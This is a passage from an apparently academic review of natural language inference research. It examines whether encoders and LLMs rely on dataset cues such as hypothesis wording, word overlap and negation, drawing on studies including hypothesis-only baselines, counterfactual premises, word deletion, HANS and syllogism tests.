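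### Cues that span both sentences

Apart from word overlap, the most obvious candidate for a cue is a pair of words, one from each sentence. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel, 2018) defines the "polarity" of such a pair as the label it most often has in the training data. Sentence pairs with "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis are mostly contradictions, so a system could label a new one correctly from those two words alone.

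A system that had only learned to associate the words "footbridge" and "bridge" with entailment would make mistakes when it matters which word comes first. If a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, it follows that two siblings are on a bridge. If she hugs him on a bridge, it doesn't follow that they are on a footbridge, but the system would still predict entailment.

The classifier with which Bowman and colleagues reached 78.2% accuracy on SNLI relies heavily on word pairs. Its features include every pair of words, one from each sentence, that share a part of speech, and similar pairs of two-word phrases. It also uses the words of the hypothesis alone and a few simple measures of length and overlap. It learns a weight for each feature but does not represent who did what to whom. Without the two-word phrases, its accuracy fell to 71.6%.

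Shallow features from both sentences can therefore take a system some way above the 67% that fastText gets from hypotheses alone. They do not get this classifier near 90%, but it dates from 2015 and a better one could probably be built. The sceptic's explanation can account for the whole score only if encoders have found richer cues.

A dataset can contain such cues and still pass a hypothesis-only test. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) describes synthetic data in which some entailed hypotheses nearly repeated the premise, and contradictions often replaced one word with its opposite. Both kinds of hypothesis may look normal when read without the premise.

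Richer cues also make it harder to state the claim that models have not learned entailment and contradiction. A system has learned something about what follows from what if it has learned that sunrise excludes sunset, that every footbridge is a bridge, and when the order matters. At some point, using such rules is part of inference rather than a substitute for it.

### What makes a correlation spurious

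Researchers often describe cues as "spurious correlations", but they use the phrase in different ways. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, find three definitions in the literature. On these definitions, a correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if:

- there is no genuine reason for it;
- it does not hold in new contexts; or
- the feature is a single word that carries any information at all about the label.

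The link between "cat" and contradiction is spurious under all three definitions. But "not" has a real connection with contradiction, and its link to the label is clearly spurious only under the last definition.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should give any information about the label. With three labels, p(label | word) should be 1/3 for every word. In their example, "amazing" usually signals praise in a film review, but negation or sarcasm can reverse it, and a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned how often reviewers use the word in praise, which isn't the same as learning how words combine into meanings.

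They also explain why collecting more data does not remove cues. Take a task with two labels, and a word that would be equally common under both if nobody interfered. Suppose that whoever assembles the data rejects a share r of the examples that have the word and the second label. Of every 100 examples with the word, 50 with the first label remain and 50 × (1 − r) with the second. The first label's share is then

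50 ÷ (50 + 50 × (1 − r)) = 1 ÷ (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the share is 0.67 however many examples one collects. A larger dataset only makes the imbalance easier to detect. For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues test each word with the statistic

z = (p̂ − 1/3) ÷ √(1/3 × 2/3 ÷ n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs and p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label. If p̂ is 0.40, z is 1.4 after 100 occurrences and 14 after 10,000. With some 28,000 words to test, their threshold works out at about 5. Words as ordinary as "for" and "to" exceed it by the widest margin for neutral pairs, presumably because both introduce purposes.

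Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise in sentences like "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence as praise, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Because the label is invariant to the first change, a model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes, so relying on "amazing" is much safer.

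A word can also affect the meaning of a text without helping to predict its label. Suppose half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain "not", as in "not disappointing" and "not delicious". Then "not" doesn't help predict the label, although deleting it would reverse the meaning of every review that contains it. Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that single words carry no information about the label only if several probabilities balance exactly, which will almost never happen in real language. Deciding which correlations are harmful therefore requires knowledge of the task as well as statistics.

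Negation is the central case for NLI. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) pair a premise about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The word "not" is necessary for the contradiction label here, since removing it removes the contradiction, but it is far from sufficient, since adding "not" to a hypothesis often produces no contradiction. A good model therefore has to use the word, and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the input. Joshi and colleagues attribute the correlation between "not" and contradiction in NLI data to both the word's meaning and the workers' habit of negating the premise.

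Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that any word can mislead, but doubt that balancing the data solves the problem. They imagine a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance two-word phrases, then longer ones, but once every combination is balanced, a model has nothing left to learn. They also think a model needs some default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive gifts, for when the context doesn't answer a question.

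Gururangan and colleagues point out that filtering out every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. Filtering out all the easy items would also remove genuine inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal".

Very few of SNLI's cues resemble "pizza". In the hypothesis "The man is sleeping", the word "sleeping" is what contradicts a caption about a man riding a bicycle. But the rule "if the hypothesis contains 'sleeping', answer contradiction" is wrong, and it works only because workers seldom wrote about sleeping except to contradict a caption. For premise 2, a correlation is best called spurious if it depends on how people chose the sentences rather than on what the sentences mean. By this definition, the link between "sleeping" and contradiction is spurious, the link between "dog" in a premise and "animal" in a hypothesis mostly isn't, and the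 cue "not" is partly spurious.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers can now have an LLM write the hypotheses, which is cheaper and faster than hiring workers but does not get rid of the cues. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three LLMs SNLI's original instructions, along with a third of the training captions and all the captions in an evaluation set. They checked 300 labels from each source by hand and trained a hypothesis-only BERT on each set.

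| Writer of the hypotheses | Labels the researchers agreed with (%) | Hypothesis-only accuracy of BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 92.7 | 72 |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 96 |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but they were also the easiest to predict from the hypothesis alone. A system could get 96% of them right without reading a premise, which makes q about 0.94. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for training. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports that a simple classifier restricted to ten words could label more than 60% of each LLM's hypotheses correctly. On SNLI, such a classifier did hardly better than always choosing the most common label.

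Some of the words the LLMs repeated came from the prompt. Llama's neutral hypotheses often contain "someone" and "catch", and Mistral's contradictions often contain "sitting" and "couch". All four words appear in the prompt's sample answers. The LLMs' hypotheses also share cues with those written by human workers. A BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, better than it did on SNLI itself. These were models from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, so more careful methods could do better.

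LLMs also wrote the hypotheses in the new pairs on which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's eight LLMs scored 93% to 100%. This is less worrying than it would be for an encoder, because the eight LLMs answered from a prompt and had no labelled examples of those pairs to learn cues from. If SNLI was in their training text, they could still have picked up the workers' habits from it, and those habits carry over to machine-written hypotheses.

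Testing an LLM without premises does not reliably rule out cues in the hypotheses. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports such a test on two LLMs. Without premises, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell from about 87% to between 21% and 24% on the normal items, and from about 77% to between 23% and 29% on the hard ones. The paper takes these below-chance scores as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple cues. But an LLM that has not been trained on a dataset's labels cannot know which words go with which label in that dataset. Without a premise, the sensible answer is usually "neutral", and a model that always gave that answer would have an average F1 of only 17% if the labels were equally common. Training a classifier on the dataset's hypotheses alone, as in the 2018 studies, would be a better test.

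## Whether models given both sentences still rely on the cues

A hypothesis-only model labels two thirds of SNLI correctly, so the wording of the hypotheses is enough to predict those labels. This doesn't show that a model given both sentences predicts them the same way, because that model can also learn from the premise.

A cue is usable if it predicts the label, and a model uses the cue if its answers depend on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, illustrate the difference with a person learning from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat to do well if the teacher hides the premise sentences, but may still learn to do the task properly if the teacher shows them. Usable cues are enough to weaken premise 2, but researchers have to test a particular model to find out how much of its score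 comes from cues.

### Cues that a hypothesis-only test misses

A hypothesis-only test can also miss cues in a dataset that is full of them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two versions of SNLI to show this. For the first, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with every label, so a hypothesis-only model can only guess, even though a model given both sentences can read the label from the premise.

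A premise-only test would catch this trick. For the second version they therefore added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, and made the label depend on the combination:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

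Each row and each column contains every label once, so neither code word reveals anything by itself. Together they reveal the label completely.

Real datasets don't contain planted code words, so the researchers looked for a natural equivalent in SNLI. BERT reached 70.1% accuracy when trained on the hypotheses alone and 74.6% when trained on the hypotheses plus the last noun of each premise. The gain equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these items, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that the boy is crying. Given only "camera" and the hypothesis, the model correctly predicted a contradiction, apparently because similar premises ending in "camera" had been paired with similar contradictions.

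Feng and colleagues attribute the whole gain to cues because the extra noun looks useless to a human. That seems fair for "camera", but a last noun like "beach" is real evidence that somebody is outdoors. Whatever the size of the gain, even the items that Gururangan and colleagues called "hard" may contain cues that their classifier missed. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested a method that looks only at how many words the two sentences share, and it did better on a sample of SNLI's hard items than on a sample of its easy ones.

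Models do use some cues of this kind. A specific verb is usually rarer than a general one that it entails, as with "sprint" and "run", so a rarer premise is a rough sign of entailment. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that three LLMs of the time were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly predict entailment when the premise was rarer than the hypothesis. According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), fine-tuning LLMs on NLI data makes them rely on this pattern more.

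### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

A model that relies only on the hypothesis should give the same answer when the premise changes. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this on RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI with both sentences. They picked 300 test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, because these were the most likely to contain cues. Then they rewrote each premise to change the correct label. In one item, the premise is that a little girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment.

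A model that used only the hypothesis would get very few of the edited items right. RoBERTa got 73% right, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six possible label changes, but 42% for the change from neutral to entailment, perhaps because hypotheses written as neutral contain motives and details that SNLI's entailments rarely have. The word-counting classifier got 16%, partly because the researchers had used it to choose the items.

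Some of the answers counted as RoBERTa's errors may be correct. A second person labelled the edited pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the agreement was a kappa of 0.78, or roughly 85% of pairs if the labels are equally common. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that strong hypothesis-only results are "agnostic warning signs", which show only that a model might be ignoring the premise.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, got a less favourable result from an automatic version of the test. They took hypotheses for which a model had predicted entailment or contradiction, and paired each with a premise from another example. "The dog barked" neither entails nor contradicts a sentence about some men being shuffled around, so the model should change its answer to neutral. Deleting the premise would be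 a worse test, because a model that has always received two sentences may behave oddly when it gets one. The researchers checked the assumption that random pairs are neutral on 50 pairs from each dataset. It held for every MNLI and RTE pair, but for only 70% of SNLI pairs, because two captions about a man can contradict each other if one has to assume that it is the same man. They therefore left SNLI out.

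When given a premise about something else entirely, models fine-tuned on RTE changed their answers at least 97% of the time, while those fine-tuned on MNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. The larger DeBERTa, which had 91.3% accuracy on MNLI, changed only 69% of its answers.

The two studies used different datasets and also replaced the premise with different things. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises settle the question, whereas a random premise has no bearing on it. MNLI's workers wrote every hypothesis about its own premise, so a model fine-tuned on MNLI has seen hardly any unrelated pairs. Both results would make sense if such models rely on the premise when it is decisive and on the wording of the hypothesis when it isn't. Neither result fits the view that they simply ignore the premise.

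Elazar and colleagues also nearly eliminated this fault in T5 by adding random pairs labelled neutral to its training data. The share of answers it changed rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. Two models can therefore get the same score while treating the premise very differently. The retrained model hasn't necessarily learned to infer anything, though. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that relied on word overlap could also do well on this test, because random pairs rarely share many words.

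### Deleting and shuffling words

Other researchers damage the sentences instead of replacing them. If a model still predicts the right label when a human reader no longer could, it must be using something other than their meaning.

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole classes of words from MNLI and ANLI in *NLI Data Sanity Check*. A BERT model fine-tuned on intact MNLI data scored 83.7% on intact sentences and 69.8% on sentences without nouns. When they removed the nouns from the training data too, the model scored 73.4% on sentences without nouns. On the first round of ANLI, deleting the nouns lowered a RoBERTa model's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%. Talman and colleagues concluded that many cues survive the deletion in MNLI and fewer do in ANLI.

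BERT correctly labelled one MNLI pair as a contradiction even with the nouns removed, when it read "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a". A person could get this right too, because "not all" and "every single" suggest a contradiction whatever the missing nouns are. So a correct answer on a pair with missing words can come from a real reason for the label in the words that remain.

*UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) shuffled the words in each sentence pair, making 100 versions in which no word stayed in its place. Its best-known result, that a fine-tuned RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version for 98.7% of MNLI items, is weak evidence because random guessing would also be right at least once in 100 tries on practically every item. Where RoBERTa had labelled the original correctly, it gave the same label to 71% of the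 shuffled versions, and where it had been wrong, it labelled 38% of them correctly. Together these figures imply an accuracy of about 68% on shuffled pairs, against 90.6% on the originals, so RoBERTa clearly uses word order but can label most pairs correctly without it.

Two experts in NLI scored 58% and 38% on a sample of 200 shuffled pairs. Sinha and colleagues take this as a sign that RoBERTa does not process sentences as people do. But the comparison favours RoBERTa, because the sample contained only shuffled versions that it had labelled correctly. Some of its success may also come from recovering the original word order. It did better on shuffled sentences whose words still had grammatically typical neighbours, and a person can roughly guess the original sentence from "bars restaurants are There and to close boats".

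### Eight LLMs without the nouns

These experiments mostly concern fine-tuned models, which could have learned the cues from labelled examples. In November 2026 Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated them on eight prompted LLMs. To compare systems with different scores, they calculate the share of its above-chance performance that each system keeps:

R = 100 × (score on damaged items − chance) ÷ (score on intact items − chance).

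On MNLI, for example, RoBERTa scores 87.8% on intact items and 72.8% when the nouns are removed, and chance is 33.3%. R is therefore 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) ÷ (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72%. An R of 100% means the damage didn't change accuracy, and an R of 0% means accuracy fell to chance.

The damage also makes LLMs give one answer more often. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items. It kept only 22% of its performance by raw accuracy, but 49% after the correction for answer preferences. The figures below include this correction for every LLM except Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, whose probabilities were not available.

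| System | Kept on MNLI without nouns (%) | Kept on ANLI without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly keeps 36% to 72% of its performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size hardly matters, as the two OLMo models show. Only Grok 4.7 keeps nearly the same share on both, but its sample was small and it is the only reasoning model in the comparison.

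Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap to MNLI's cues, many of which remain when the nouns are deleted. Part of the gap probably also arises because ANLI's passages are mostly about particular people, places and works, so deleting the nouns removes more of what the questions are about.

Given only the hypothesis, six of the LLMs kept 17% to 39% of their performance on MNLI and 15% to 37% on ANLI, and three of them kept more on ANLI than on MNLI. If the hypotheses help about as much on both benchmarks, they can't explain the whole performance gap between the two.

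On ANLI, the help may come from knowledge of the world. Many of its hypotheses are about real people and places, and an LLM may know whether they are true. McKenna and colleagues found that such knowledge also causes errors. They asked LLMs whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, then tested them on the same hypothesis with a random premise. For example, the hypothesis that George Bush is a politician from Texas was paired with the premise that he had lived in Texas. The LLMs were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if they had judged the hypothesis to be true. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis saw a similar effect on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark whose questions contain no obvious cues. Without the evidence passages, five LLMs kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance.

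LLMs that reason at length have even more ways to answer when text is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined 12 such models that saw only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, and found that they exploited patterns in the options but also recalled facts and eliminated options. Success on partial input is therefore not always a sign of a shallow trick, although an NLI model that sees only the hypothesis cannot have taken its answer from the premise.

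### Memorised test items

LLMs learn from web text, and MNLI has been online for years, so a model might have memorised the test items and recognise them even without their nouns. Elazar and colleagues suspected something like this of GPT-3. Without solved examples in the prompt, it changed 93% of its answers when they replaced the premise with a random one. With nine examples it changed only 62%, although its accuracy on the ordinary items went up. Memorised labels could explain why a model scores well but keeps its answers when the premise changes. They don't obviously explain why GPT-3 kept more of its answers when the prompt included more examples.

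If models have memorised the items, damaging the items should reduce accuracy less on those that occur in the training text. If models instead use cues in the hypothesis, the damage should reduce accuracy less on items with such cues, whether or not the models have seen them.

To check the first prediction, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and 72% of those in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia. Of the 448 MNLI hypotheses long enough to search for, only 18 appeared. The training data thus contains many of the source texts but few of the test items. Items whose premises appeared there were no more robust. Across 80 comparisons, the average difference was 0.8 points in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Only seven differences were statistically reliable, some in each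 direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

This is modest evidence against memorisation. A premise without its hypothesis and label doesn't reveal the answer, and there were too few matching hypotheses to test. The search also used OLMo 2's training data instead of OLMo 3's, and would have missed reworded copies. Madaan and colleagues had earlier trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared their scores on items with and without overlapping text. They found practically no inflation on SNLI or MNLI, and they too suspected that the overlap came from public sources of the premises.

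To test the second prediction, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to sort MNLI's items into easy and hard, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones when they deleted the nouns, and 18.1 points less when they deleted the premise. When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the three LLMs most robust on MNLI lost 2 to 4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones.

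Only Qwen and the two OLMo models fit the prediction well. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. So there is little sign that the models behind commercial interfaces rely on hypothesis cues on MNLI itself. However, no one can rule out that they memorised MNLI, because their training data is secret.

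### New pairs with and without the cues

New items get around this problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new Wikipedia-based pairs, 368 in all, are too recent for any of the eight LLMs to have memorised. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote most of the hypotheses, in two styles. For 168 pairs they followed MNLI's instructions and saw examples from MNLI. For another 148 they had instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. (The remaining 52 pairs come from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.)

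The classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly, compared with 54.3% on MNLI itself, so the MNLI-style pairs have stronger cues than the original. It labelled 41.9% of the "cue-free" pairs correctly, which is still above chance, and those pairs may contain other cues that it cannot detect. Proebsting and Poliak found that hypothesis-only models trained on one LLM's sentences did much better on other LLMs' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that LLMs share writing habits of their own.

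The table shows each LLM's accuracy on the intact pairs and the share of its above-chance performance that remained when the pairs were damaged. The last test did not include Grok 4.7.

| LLM | Intact: MNLI style / cue-free (%) | Without nouns: MNLI style / cue-free (%) | Only nouns and verbs: MNLI style / cue-free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
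| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | – |

When nouns are removed, all eight LLMs keep more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the comparison set, and about as much as on MNLI. The LLMs can't have seen the MNLI-style pairs, so memorisation of test items isn't needed to explain this robustness. When everything except nouns and verbs is removed, all seven LLMs tested keep less of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the comparison set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models exploit cues carried by function words, the small grammatical words lost in this second deletion.

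Sound inference could also produce this reversal, so it is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it appears. Negation words occur in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. Take the premise "The committee approved the plan" and the hypothesis "The committee did not approve the plan". Without nouns, these become "The approved the" and "The did not approve the", and a careful reader would still suspect a contradiction. With only nouns and verbs, they become "committee approved plan" and "committee did approve plan", and the contradiction disappears. A reader who understood negation perfectly would therefore show the same reversal on such pairs. The experiment shows that the answers depend on function words, but relying on "not" isn't necessarily a shortcut, because the word often creates the contradiction as well as being a cue to it.

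The results also have more ordinary limits. Most pairs were labeled by just one volunteer, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so cues are not the only difference between the two styles. Some of the gaps are small (DeepSeek's is 53% against 49%), and the agreement among eight LLMs is weaker evidence because they all answered the same few hundred pairs.

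On intact pairs that mostly lacked MNLI's best-known cues, all eight LLMs still labelled 93% to 98% correctly, only one to five points below their scores on the MNLI-style pairs. That difference is a rough estimate of how much the cues help when nothing is missing, and it could be larger on harder items. But these LLMs don't need the cues to label simple pairs, even if they rely on them when half the sentence is missing.

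We can't say the same of fine-tuned encoders, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test them on the new pairs. An encoder that had learned MNLI's cues from its training pairs might lose much more accuracy without them.

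## Tests on sentence pairs unlike the training data

Premise 3 of the argument from accuracy is that a system behaves the same way on other sentence pairs as it does on the test set. An encoder's score on MNLI is poor evidence for this, because workers wrote the training and test pairs under the same instructions. Researchers therefore also use out-of-distribution tests, which keep the task the same but use pairs that differ systematically from the training data.

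A test on sentence pairs unlike the training data is most informative when inference and a suspected shortcut give different answers. Suppose, to take an example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), that a model answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. It will correctly label the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but this correct answer doesn't reveal that it ignored the grammar. If the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", the hypothesis no longer follows, but the model will still answer "entailment". On a set of pairs like this second one, a model with the shortcut should score close to 0%, and a model that works out who paid whom should score close to 100%. A score on such a set can therefore be much stronger evidence than a score of 90% on MNLI.

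### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built a whole test set this way and called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They suspected that models learn three shortcuts from MNLI:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken string of words within it. "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".
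- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI favors the overlap, subsequence and constituent shortcuts because they usually give the right answer where they apply. When a hypothesis in the training set uses only words from its premise, the overlap shortcut is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. The subsequence shortcut is right in 1,274 cases and wrong in 72, and the constituent shortcut is right in 1,004 and wrong in 58. Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a model from learning the overlap shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap shortcut for everything else.

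Accuracy on MNLI can't reveal the problem because only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, are exceptions to the overlap shortcut. If the test set is similar, a model could always follow the shortcut and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A program generated HANS's 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates. There are ten templates for each shortcut, which gives the right answer on five and the wrong answer on the other five. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence would be plausible, because a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the test needs. It was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction, so they used just two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment". HANS therefore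 can't show whether a model distinguishes neutral pairs from contradictions.

BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI, were nearly perfect on most templates where "entailment" was the correct answer. On the 15 templates where the shortcuts fail, 50 of the 60 accuracy scores (one per model per template) were below 10%, whereas guessing would get 50%. BERT did best on average, and the table shows its accuracy on ten of these templates.

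| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis, which does not follow | BERT correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 |
| Overlap | The senators were recommended by the managers. | The senators recommended the managers. | 0 |
| Overlap | The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents advised the tourists. | 39 |
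| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist resigned. | The scientist resigned. | 6 |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50 |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22 |
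| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes mentioned the author. | The athletes mentioned the author. | 1 |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8 |

The 0% accuracy when subject and object are swapped is the most striking result, because BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. They conclude that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that it had not learned from MNLI how that information affects inference.

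Some of BERT's 39% accuracy on sentences with "and" may reflect a general tendency not to answer "entailment" when the premise contains "and", rather than partial understanding. BERT failed to answer "entailment" for 23% of the overlap pairs with "and" in which the hypothesis does follow, as "The secretaries encouraged the actors" follows from "The secretaries encouraged the scientists and the actors".

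Some low scores on HANS are not clear evidence of a shortcut, because HANS uses the strict definition of entailment and MNLI's annotators often did not. "Probably the artists saw the authors" is a good reason to believe that they did, so a model that had learned the annotators' looser standard could reasonably answer "entailment". Something similar is true of the example in which the tourists said they knew about the lawyer. But neither standard supports inferring "The artist mentioned the senators" from "The senators mentioned the artist".

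The test is also harder for people than MNLI is. McCoy and colleagues recruited 200 workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the 95 who made no mistakes on ten very easy control items. They were right 76% of the time, whereas another study had found that Mechanical Turk workers were 92% accurate on MNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of HANS scored 97%. Unlike the models, the workers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it didn't (77%), so they were probably confused or tired rather than using the overlap shortcut.

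Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, repeated the test with newly trained encoders. BERT scored 52.4% overall, barely above the 50% a model would get by always answering "entailment". RoBERTa, which usually scores only a few points higher than BERT on MNLI, reached 74.5%. Both scores are averages of three training runs.

| Encoder | Overlap shortcut fails (%) | Subsequence shortcut fails (%) | Constituent shortcut fails (%) | All of HANS (%) |
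|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| RoBERTa | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |

Training on MNLI therefore doesn't always produce the overlap shortcut, although RoBERTa still did worse than guessing on the other two. Chance also affects the scores. BERT's score of 9.5% has a standard deviation of 9.8 points across the three runs, which differed only in their random starting conditions.

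HANS sentences are artificial, so a model could conceivably rely on word overlap there and not on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava tested for this shortcut on MNLI itself by having GPT-4o rewrite pairs so that the two sentences shared fewer words but the correct label stayed the same. Both encoders then gave "entailment" a lower probability. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten NLI pairs had kept their label, and a rewrite can change more than the overlap. The drop still suggests that shared words influence the encoders' answers on ordinary test items as well.

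### Syllogisms

HANS mostly tests whether a model keeps track of grammar. Gubelmann and colleagues tested a more traditional part of logic, the syllogisms that Aristotle described. They took 12 valid forms and altered them by hand to get 12 contradictions and 12 neutral pairs, 36 patterns in all. A program filled each pattern with every combination of 15 nationalities, 15 occupations and 15 hobbies, which produced 36 × 15 × 15 × 15 = 121,500 items. Changing a single word can change the label, as in the example about Germans:

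| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| All Germans are childcare workers and all childcare workers are fingerprint collectors. | All Germans are fingerprint collectors. | entailment |
| All Germans are childcare workers and all childcare workers are fingerprint collectors. | No Germans are fingerprint collectors. | contradiction |
| All Germans are childcare workers and some childcare workers are fingerprint collectors. | All Germans are fingerprint collectors. | neutral |

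All seven models tested were trained on MNLI, and four were also trained on SNLI. They scored from 81% to 89% on MNLI. On the syllogisms, they did well on entailments and contradictions, but none got more than 10% of the neutral items right. BART, the largest model, correctly labeled 95% of the entailments, 83% of the contradictions and 7% of the neutral items. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had the best overall score on the syllogisms, at 65%.

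The models' answers largely fit a simple rule, which gives "entailment" if both sentences or neither contain "some" or a negation, and "contradiction" if only one does. In the first example, neither sentence has "some" or a negation, so the rule correctly gives "entailment". In the second, only the hypothesis has a negation ("No"), so the rule correctly gives "contradiction". In the third, only the premise has "some", so the rule wrongly gives "contradiction".

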